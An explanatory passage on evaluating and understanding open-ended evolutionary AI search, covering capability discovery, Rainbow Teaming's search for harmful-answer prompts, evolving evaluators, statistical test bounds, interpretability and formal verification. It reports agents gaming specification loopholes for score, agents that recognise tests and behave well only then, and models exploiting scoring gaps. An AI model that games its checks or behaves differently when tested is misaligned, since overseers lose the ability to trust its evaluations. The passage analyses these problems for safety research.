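A scheduler that skips transactions fails at a task someone has described, so a better evaluator can catch it. But an open-ended search may produce abilities that nobody described or expected, and a test made for known abilities won't measure them. Algebra questions, for example, won't show whether a system can break into computers.

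A fixed test can make progress look like decline. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go programs, gives an example in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint. Over 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. A test of the human openings would have shown its skill falling when it dropped them. Top players now use openings that it invented, which nobody could have put in a test beforehand.

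### Automated capability discovery

One way to find unlisted abilities is to search for tasks instead of solutions. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a language model called the scientist searches for tasks that show what another model, the subject, can do. The two can be copies of the same model.

1. **Context.** The program shows the scientist a random sample of tasks from an archive. At first the archive holds only trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
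2. **Proposal.** The scientist writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions, examples and a scoring method. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. **Novelty check.** The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist discards the proposal unless it is interestingly different from them.
4. **Attempt.** The subject tries the task several times. Code checks the answer if only one is right, and otherwise a language model judges it.
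5. **Return to the archive.** The program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness. Either way, the task can inspire later ones.

Lu and colleagues ran this loop for 5,000 proposals with each pair of models.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,395 |

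The tasks cost about 10 cents each and ranged from puzzles and programming to legal questions. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

People who checked the tasks GPT-4o had written for itself considered 92.2 percent of them clear and valid. They also marked the answers, and the automatic scorer agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of scorer-accepted answers that people also accepted with the share of human-accepted answers that the scorer also accepted. The scorer accepted slightly too many answers, and agreement fell on the hardest tasks. This drop in agreement is a serious weakness because an unexpected ability is likely to show up on hard tasks.

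The results also depend on the scientist. Claude found more than twice as many tasks for GPT-4o as GPT-4o found for itself, and many were more unusual, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections of tasks, so changing the scientist probably reveals more than running the same one again. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new at the end, which suggests the search had not found everything. The search also covered only single written replies, so it wouldn't have found abilities that need many steps and tools.

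*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), from Sakana AI, extends the method by evolving the tasks and the models together. A scientist makes a task harder if most of the current models pass it and easier if most fail. New models come from merging the parameters of two parents and adding noise. At the end, the program picks a group of models that together solve as many of the generated tasks as possible, and the researchers test the group on outside benchmarks.

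These benchmark results use a measure called coverage, which counts a question as solved if at least one model in the group answers it correctly. On average, groups of eight evolved models beat one much larger model by 10.2 percent, but the larger model had only one try per question. The evolved groups' lead over an ordinary small model that got eight tries was only 2.0 percent, so most of the advantage came from having more attempts.

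Other tools find examples of a failure, but a person has to think of the failure first. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, which is useful before a release. It takes a description such as "ignores instructions" and searches for kinds of prompts that make a model behave that way.

### A map of failures

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses quality diversity to search for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. Its archive is a MAP-Elites grid of ten kinds of risk, such as fraud or violence, and ten styles of request, such as role play or slang, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. When the search produces a new prompt for a cell, a judge model compares the answers to the new and old prompts, and the cell keeps the prompt that got the more harmful answer. For each open model tested, more than 90 percent of the prompts in the archive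 got harmful answers after 2,000 rounds.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a safety classifier called Llama Guard, which gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. The search kept the prompt whose answer scored higher. This version did better than the original when Llama Guard scored the results, but worse when GPT-4 did, because the search had overfitted to Llama Guard's scoring. GPT-4 had no part in choosing the prompts. The archive also nearly stopped changing once the scores approached 1, because no new prompt could score above 1.

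Comparing answers in pairs avoids that ceiling, since one answer can always be worse than another. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of any preference for the answer shown first. A search could still find answers that the judge wrongly prefers, so an independent check is still needed. GPT-4 seems a reasonable choice for that check, since on 100 sample answers it agreed with people 81 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 83 percent of the time.

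The grid helps the search cover many known kinds of failure. But Samvelyan and colleagues chose the categories in advance, so a failure that fits none of them has no cell of its own.

### Tests that change with the system

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained one of the models, Llama 2, to refuse 1,200 of their prompts. On 300 other prompts from the same method, the share that worked fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39 percent of the new prompts worked. Training had made the old prompts a poor test of the model, but a new search could still find its remaining weaknesses.

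In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator also evolves. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a self-editing agent by its descendants. Each candidate in the archive is a folder of code that contains an agent for the task, such as a coder; an evaluator, such as a code reviewer; and a meta-agent that can edit all of this code.

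1. **Freeze.** The program picks one evaluator and keeps it unchanged for a period, so that every coder faces the same reviewer.
2. **Search.** The meta-agents make altered copies of the folders. The program tests the new coders, and it also tests the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. **Compare.** At a checkpoint, the program compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if it does better.
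4. **Erase.** After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the others, such as the results of running the code.
5. **Toughen.** In some experiments, work that the old reviewer accepted becomes extra test material, and later reviewers earn points for rejecting it.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, roughly the value that the true accuracy has a 95 percent chance of exceeding. A reviewer with 8 right out of 10 gets an estimate of 53 percent, while one with 75 right out of 100 gets 67 percent and wins. This makes it harder for a reviewer to take over through a short lucky streak. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, which limits how much old work is scored again.

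The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a search whose evaluator stayed fixed. Both searches ran the coders' code against the benchmark's tests, and their system also used the evolving reviewer. The table shows the percentage of 28 held-out tasks solved. All the coders used GPT-6 Astra, and both searches ran it at low effort.

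| Effort in the final test | GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold | Fixed evaluator | Evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

At low effort, the two evolved coders solved 21 and 23 of the 28 tasks. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, especially since each search ran only once. With so few tasks, a coder that solves 23 could plausibly have a true success rate between about 64 and 92 percent.

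The reviewers' verdicts also probably did not produce the lead. Every evolved reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 percent of the code that failed its tests, so they hardly distinguished good work from bad. The last accepted only 21 percent of failing code, but it also accepted only 35 percent of working code, and it took over after the search had found the winning coder. The lead may instead have come from improvements shared by both roles, since 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected code that both used or changed both at once.

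The evolving evaluator had a clearer effect on the review of scientific papers. The reviewer from the ordinary search strongly favored AI-written papers over human-written ones, so Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The table shows the percentage of papers accepted.

| Papers | Reviewer from ordinary search | Reviewer also rewarded for rejecting AI papers |
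|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 45 | 32 |
| Written by the AI from the ordinary search | 64 | 10 |
| Written by the AIs from the new search | 81–86 | 29–31 |

Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with AI and human work. That is true of papers by the AIs from its own search, but it was much harsher on papers by the other AI. Even equal acceptance rates wouldn't prove that it was fair, because no human experts judged the AI papers. If those papers were worse than the human ones, a fair reviewer would accept fewer of them. The new reviewer also matched the real decisions on human papers less often than the other reviewer did, 80 percent of the time compared with 88 percent.

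### What has to stay fixed?

If an evaluator and the system it scores change together, a rising score may only mean that they have adapted to each other. Iacob and colleagues also evolved an AI that writes mathematical proofs. Three automatic graders gave its proofs an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the graders had evolved alongside the proof writer. Without that grader, the evolved system scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. These differences are tiny for a test of 20 problems, but the evolved system led only when that grader was included.

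Keeping the evaluator fixed during the search doesn't solve this either. In one run with a fixed reviewer, the writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to score it, so the score could no longer show whether the papers were improving. The search therefore needs a test that can change, along with a separate fixed test for judging its progress.

In competitive games, old opponents can serve as the fixed test. Suppose a population that always plays rock evolves to play paper, and then scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but the third loses to the first. A match against a stored copy of the first version would reveal this. Such matches can reveal lost skills, but not weaknesses against new kinds of opponent, such as the weaknesses researchers found in copies of AlphaZero.

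For other work, the fixed test can be a set of held-out tasks or human judgement. Held-out tasks are easy to reuse, but they become part of the search if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions. People can recognise kinds of success or failure that nobody had listed, but they are slow and may be unable to judge work beyond their own skill. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a poor anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to what it can measure. It therefore makes sense to use several kinds of outside test and to keep at least one from influencing any decision in the search.

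### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent, because a system that fails more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

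| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Three hundred trials without a failure may be enough for a system that suggests recipes, but not for one that could cause a disaster with a single mistake.

The trials have to be independent. If a tester uses 10 different prompts 30 times each, and each prompt either always works or always fails, there are only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent.

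Developers must also not use the test trials to choose the system. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 agents that each fail 1 percent of the time. About 49 of them will pass all 300 trials by luck. If developers pick one of those, its clean record is no evidence that it is safer than the rest. This is the winner's curse again, and developers can correct for it by testing the chosen agent on 300 new trials.

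Even then, the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. After its training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 0.3 percent of 300 prompts, or about one. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate for prompts of that kind is about 1.6 percent. That bound doesn't apply to the new search, which succeeded 39 percent of the time, because the search produced different prompts, chosen for their success against the new version. The 39 percent isn't the failure rate in ordinary use either, since few people work so hard to get a harmful answer.

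The bound also applies only to the version tested. Iacob and colleagues' search on DeepSWE produced an archive of 82 agents. Testing each agent 300 times would take 24,600 trials, and a single coding attempt can last up to three hours. Open-ended systems are even harder to test because they may create new situations as well as new versions of themselves.

Developers can reduce the amount of testing by testing only the versions they intend to keep. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a weakness in a model and tries to repair it. The system accepts a repair only if the changed model does better than the unchanged one on cases kept out of the search, without getting unacceptably worse elsewhere. It then looks for new failures in the accepted version and keeps the original for comparison, which can reveal a slow decline. If each of ten versions is half a point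 worse than the one before at some task, every change looks harmless, but the final version is five points worse than the original.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, EvalRx improved performance for all 12 combinations of model family and input type, by 5.8 points on average. But it starts from a fixed set of cases with known answers, so it is better suited to repairing known abilities than to discovering new ones.

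### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. The self-copying programs that evolved to stop copying during tests are a simple counterexample.

Here are four invented agents. The third recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, and the fourth recognises every test.

| Agent | Failure rate in normal use | Failure rate in tests | Chance of 300 clean trials |
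|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Recognises most tests | 5% | 0.5% | 22% |
| Recognises all tests | 5% | 0% | 100% |

A search that keeps only agents with a clean record favours the most deceptive agent over the careful one. The fourth agent is 20 times as likely to survive as the ordinary one, although it fails five times as often in normal use. Safety tests that decide which agents reproduce can therefore select for agents that recognise when they are being tested.

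Changing the evaluator may not be enough to prevent this. Iacob and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang, which found that models can learn to exploit the gap between a score and its purpose as a reusable skill, and that they adapted when the evaluator changed. This suggests that a model can learn to respond to how it is scored as well as to the task, although that is not the same as recognising a test.

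A system is less likely to recognise a test that closely resembles normal use. Developers can build tests from records of real requests, then check a random sample of the system's real work by the same standards. If the system fails much more often in real work, the tests were misleading. But this check works only for failures that are common enough to appear in the sample and mild enough to risk. For rare and dangerous behaviour, developers have to rely on simulations, which are the tests a capable system is most likely to recognise.

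## Can people understand what evolution has built?

Knowing how a system works helps people predict what it will do in situations its tests didn't cover. Evolved systems are often hard to understand because nobody designed their parts or chose what each part does.

### Thompson's circuit

The best-known example is an electronic circuit in Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson used a chip with a 64 by 64 grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. He used evolution to configure a 10 by 10 corner of the grid.

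The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had neither a clock nor external timing parts. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, and Thompson tested every one on the real chip. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier searches had failed when the score depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. The new search ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. From about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect.

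Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and released any cell whose fixing made the circuit worse. This left 32 cells that mattered. A few of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of these made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

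The circuit also depended on temperature. It had evolved at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and it worked perfectly within that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output sometimes flickered to the wrong voltage. He expected the circuit to have trouble on other chips too, but in this paper he only moved it to a different corner of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7 percent there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

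Selection could use these physical effects because every candidate ran on real hardware and the score didn't penalise circuits that relied on them. Engineers deliberately avoid such effects. They divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts interact so that they can understand each one separately. Thompson proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. That should make circuits more reliable, but not necessarily easier to understand.

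### A skull, a butterfly and an apple

Some evolved networks are surprisingly tidy. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the Picbreeder skull network and two others, which draw a butterfly and an apple, with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images.

These networks take a pixel's position and return its colour, so each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how the network builds the image. To make the comparison fair, Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into a standard layered one that does the same calculation. They then gave a copy random weights (the strengths of its connections) and trained it until its image looked the same as the original.

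In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and continues through the later ones. In the trained network, it appears only in the final image, after 12 layers of irregular patches. The researchers also found a weight that makes the evolved skull wink and another that swings the apple's stem to one side, in addition to the one that moves the skull's mouth. They found no such controls in the trained skull network.

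Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network works out the same thing more than once, for example separately for each half of the skull, and entangled because one weight affects features that should be independent. They chose which weight changes to print but published the full set. They also tried random combinations of weights, in case the trained network's features were spread over several neurons, and the difference remained.

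An ordinary test of the output would miss this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can give the same outputs on all the observed data and still respond differently when something inside them changes.

Three images are a small sample, though, and people had picked them out of thousands. Visitors may also have kept breeding the networks whose offspring still looked like something, which would favour tidy ones. Evolution alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce tidy networks. When Woolley and Stanley used the same algorithm to evolve networks that reproduced existing Picbreeder images, the results had more neurons and connections than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore affect tidiness more than using gradients does. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing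 the images, which could show whether human taste matters, but it did not aim to reproduce the quality of the networks.

The step from these networks to large language models is bigger still. A network that learns a single skull can succeed by memorising each half. In a language model's training data, the same idea appears in millions of texts, so learning it once is more useful. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the total wrong for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They reply that a model can give right answers and still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network is. That is possible, but then only looking inside the large models can settle the question.

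### Can gradient descent learn tidy networks?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that it can, with help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked on the same three images, repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retraining the rest. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its neurons showed much clearer symmetry. The method worked well only at certain network depths, which differed from image to image.

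Researchers measured tidiness by changing each weight slightly and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on all three images, while the researchers' own method always scored above zero. One weakness of the measure is that a weight that does almost nothing also passes.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley from the original study, took another approach in *Are UFOs Real?*. During training, a small second network compresses the main network's activity and then reconstructs it, and the main network is penalised when the reconstruction is poor. Since regular patterns are easier to compress, this pushes the main network towards them. On the butterfly, the method produced visibly more regular neurons.

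They also tested whether tidiness is useful. Small networks that learn division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock) often memorise the examples first and solve new problems only much later. With a standard penalty on large weights, the networks took a median of 98,000 training steps over eight random seeds to solve new problems. Adding the best version of the second network cut the median to about 8,000. However, each step takes more computation, and the method hasn't been tried on large models.

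These results make it less likely that tidy networks require an open-ended search, as Kumar and colleagues had suggested they might, but they don't show how fractured today's large models are. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly internal patterns for counting, colours and days of the week, but also cite a finding that GPT-5 got 18.3 percent worse at following instructions when the prompts changed in ways that didn't affect their meaning. They suggest that models may be well organised on common topics and fractured on rare ones.

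### Why some evolved networks have modules

A network is modular if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. People can then study one group at a time. Thompson wasn't surprised that his circuit had no modules, because nothing in the way he encoded it favoured them.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that networks evolve modules when each connection carries a fitness penalty. Suppose a network has eight inputs, four from each half of an image, and two neurons to process each half. Connecting every input to every neuron takes 32 connections, but only 16 are needed. If there is no penalty, the other 16 can stay as long as their effects cancel out. A penalty makes every mutation that removes a needless connection raise fitness, until the network processes the two halves separately.

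In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a penalty on connections makes evolved networks hierarchical, with modules arranged in levels. Without the penalty, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical. Networks evolved with the penalty also performed better and adapted faster to new environments.

The way a search represents a network can also affect how modular the network is. In a method called HyperNEAT-LEO, a small network generates the wiring of a larger one, with one output for whether each connection exists and another for its strength. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) notes that this has been found to promote modularity.

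Which connections are removed matters as well as how many. In Do and colleagues' test, the standard methods that scored zero had removed just as many connections as the successful one.

### Reading evolved code

People can read evolved programs line by line. *EVIL Baseline* describes short Python programs that a language model evolved for three scientific tasks, including filling gaps in a series of measurements. The programs were competitive with leading neural networks and ran orders of magnitude faster. The search could find each one in minutes for less than a dollar.

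Reading the code can also explain why a search has stalled. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved reinforcement learning algorithms made of five components. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the best program beat the starting one by only 1.4 percent. The score alone couldn't show whether the task was hard or the search had been poor. The code showed that three of the five components were unchanged and that the program lacked an improvement found in nearly all the other winners, a way of measuring errors that is less sensitive to extreme values. Li and colleagues restarted the search from a stronger program and gained 27.3 percent. This supports the view that the first search had been poor, although results on this task varied a lot between seeds.

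But evolved code is often cluttered. Selection does not favour removing a line that does no harm, so unused calculations and duplicate checks build up. Researchers in genetic programming call this bloat. Thompson's circuit had a similar problem, since 68 of its 100 cells could be held constant without affecting its behaviour.

The code a person reads may not be the code that runs, because a program may fall back on the original component without warning if a new one fails. Li and colleagues checked every winner for this. Readers can also miss deletions, such as the removal of five characters that stopped a memory-saving program from saving any memory.

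### Finding the change that mattered

An archive that keeps every ancestor lets researchers trace where an ability came from. They can follow the lineage, the chain of ancestors from the first candidate to the last. They can also remove one change from the final version and test it again (ablation), or restart the search several times from a stored ancestor (replay).

Here is an invented lineage for a program that plans delivery routes. The last column shows how many of 20 new searches, started from the version in that row, reached a score of 80.

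| Version | Change | Score | Final score without this change | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting program: go to the nearest stop | 60 | – | 3 of 20 |
| 1 | List each stop's neighbours | 59 | 61 | 12 of 20 |
| 2 | Use the list to swap neighbouring stops | 75 | 60 | 13 of 20 |
| 3 | Try three starting points | 76 | 84 | 13 of 20 |
| 4 | Keep swapping until nothing improves | 84 | 76 | – |

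Version 1 was a stepping stone, though from the scores alone it looks like a small mistake and version 2 looks like the breakthrough. Ablation shows that the list added in version 1 was essential, because the swaps don't work without it, and that trying three starting points no longer helps. The replays show that success became much more likely once the list existed, even though adding it had lowered the score.

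Ablation can mislead when several parts each have a small effect. In Thompson's automatic test, some cells could be held constant one at a time with no measurable harm, but holding all of them constant together clearly damaged the circuit. He had to check these cells by watching the output for minutes at a time. Two parts that can replace each other cause a similar problem, since removing either one alone changes nothing.

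In the skull's lineage, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, well before the image looked like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull. Kumar and colleagues argue that the skull network is tidy because it inherited this symmetry. The order of events is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Replaying evolution from just before and just after the symmetry appeared would be a stronger test.

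Lineages are harder to follow in program evolution because the language model's prompt usually includes several earlier programs, and an idea may come from one that isn't recorded as the parent. Researchers therefore need to store the prompts as well as the programs.

### Are evolved systems harder to understand than trained ones?

How well people can understand an evolved system depends on the kind of system. Thompson's circuit is harder to understand than one an engineer would design, but this compares it with a designed system rather than a trained one. The three small image networks from Picbreeder are easier to understand than their trained counterparts, though this may be due to the people who bred them.

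The billions of parameters a large language model had before tuning probably do more to make it hard to understand than the tuning method does. Evolution strategies may still make it harder to see what tuning has changed, because they change far more of the parameters than GRPO does.

Evolved programs are usually easier to understand than a neural network that does the same job, but that advantage shrinks when the program trains or calls a network. People can read the algorithms that Li and colleagues evolved, and the scaffolds that some agents rewrite for themselves, but not the networks those programs train or call. The notes that made one coding agent more willing to write harmful programs were also readable, but they looked like ordinary programming advice, so reading them would probably not have revealed the danger.

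## What can be proved about an evolved system, and what stays unpredictable?

Tests and inspection provide evidence about a system, but a proof can cover every case. People can often prove that something a search produced is correct. It is much harder to prove how the search itself, or an agent it produced, will behave in future.

### Checking a product

Multiplying two complex numbers, *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di*, means computing *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc*, which normally takes four multiplications. Suppose a search produces a method that uses three.

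1. Calculate *p* = *ac*, *q* = *bd* and *r* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*).
2. Give *p* − *q* and *r* − *p* − *q* as the two answers.

Expanding *r* gives *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd*, and subtracting *p* and *q* leaves *ad* + *bc*. The method is therefore correct for all numbers, whether a mathematician or an evolutionary search produced it. Testing it on sample numbers would be weaker evidence, because a version missing the last "− *q*" would still pass every test in which *b* or *d* was zero.

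A computer can verify AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices by expanding its 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients. This check covers only that method, so the next program AlphaEvolve writes may still be wrong or exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

Developers don't have to trust the search if they verify every result they use. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new circuit had to pass checks to confirm that it still worked correctly, and engineers then included it in an upcoming chip.

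The same approach makes unreliable language models useful in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a gap. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent working this way resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each.

### DeepMind's quantum algorithms

Proofs are especially valuable for quantum algorithms because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, and nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could run the large ones. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google described a way around this problem in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*.

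1. **Specify.** Researchers write down in Lean what a program must do and how to count its cost. They leave blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs.
2. **Search.** Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 design programs and fill in the blanks.
3. **Verify.** A separate program checks each submission. It rejects any that change the specification, add assumptions, leave a proof unfinished or misstate the cost.
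4. **Share.** A verified program goes into a shared wiki if it cuts the cost by at least 5 percent, and other teams can build on it. Every four hours, the teams also discuss unproved ideas in an online conference.

The table shows four of the five tasks. Cost is the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that take a lot of resources on error-corrected machines.

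| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290-fold |
| Simulating how fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Simulating a light-sensitive molecule of 47 atoms | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Finding the energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

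The three simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to have.

Shirobokov and colleagues do not describe an evolutionary algorithm. Each researcher set up a team in their own way, and no program kept a population and chose parents from it. But teams did build on earlier solutions, as in program evolution. In the molecule task, for example, the record passed from one team to another eight times.

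In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search in which an independent evaluator verified and scored each circuit. On seven of eight tasks, the search found circuits that used both fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive gates than the best earlier ones.

### Proofs depend on specifications

Lean can't check whether a specification describes what people want. In the quantum work, agents found loopholes in specifications. For example, they exploited the way one specification counted a certain kind of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit. Lean accepted the circuit because it satisfied the specification as written, so the researchers had to rewrite the specification.

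A specification also limits what a search can find. In the fusion task, a circuit only had to be correct for arrangements of electrons that can exist in nature. At most two electrons can occupy the same point of the simulated grid, and the agents used this rule to cut the number of main steps by a factor of 12.8. In the molecule task, the agents couldn't save steps this way because the researchers, to match the earlier work, required correct results even for impossible arrangements.

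In *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026), an AI system translated 505 of 509 items from a quantum computing textbook into Lean and corrected 24 errors. A similar difficulty arose here. The translations had to preserve the physical meaning as well as be mathematically correct, since a valid proof about the wrong equation would be useless.

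Nobody has written a full specification for open-ended behaviour. "The list is in order" is easy to state exactly, but "the agent does no harm" would need a definition of harm that covers things the agent hasn't invented yet. Developers can still specify narrower properties, such as that the agent never changes certain files.

### Rice's theorem

Even with an exact specification of what a program should do, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets it, unless every program does or none does. Henry Rice proved this in 1953 for all properties of a program's behaviour.

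No checker can always determine whether a program will ever send an email. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program P eventually finishes. We would write a new program that runs P with its email blocked, then sends an email once P has finished. The new program sends an email exactly when P finishes, so checking it for email would settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine this.

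A checker can still answer correctly for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and people designed it with verification in mind.

A search could keep only programs that come with a proof, but it would then have to discard good programs whose proofs it couldn't find, just as a Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove.

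Developers can also block an action instead of predicting it. They may be unable to tell whether an evolved program will ever try to send an email, but they can run it on a computer with no network connection. They then need to verify only the barrier, which works the same way for every program the search produces. But a barrier can have flaws, and many useful agents need access to email, files or the internet.

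### What can be verified about neural networks?

We can verify a neural network's answer to a single input despite Rice's theorem, because the calculation always ends after a fixed number of steps. Verifying the network as a whole is hard because there are so many cases to check.

A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and has two such neurons. The first receives 2*x*, the second receives 2*x* − 1, and the network outputs the first neuron's value minus the second's. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

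The first neuron's value lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the output can't exceed 2. Splitting the problem into two cases shows that it can't exceed 1. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second neuron is at zero and the output is 2*x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is larger, the output is 2*x* − (2*x* − 1), which is exactly 1.

Each neuron added can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs use quickly computed bounds to rule out most of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks this size that were designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

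Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. They mostly prove that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular image can't change its label. Large language models are harder to verify, partly because they have thousands of times as many parameters. The relevant inputs are also harder to define mathematically than a small change in brightness, because a request for help with a crime, for example, can take endless forms.

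These verification methods work the same way whether evolution or gradient descent set the network's parameters. Short evolved programs can be easier to verify than either kind of network.

### Creativity and control

Developers could make an open-ended search easier to verify by restricting what it can produce, but they run it to find things they didn't expect. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies trying to develop a new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they share, which probably slows progress greatly.

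The results of evolution are hard to control because the designer influences them only indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes intelligence will evolve in a simulated world may reward only survival and reproduction. A small change to the rules of that world could have large and unexpected effects.

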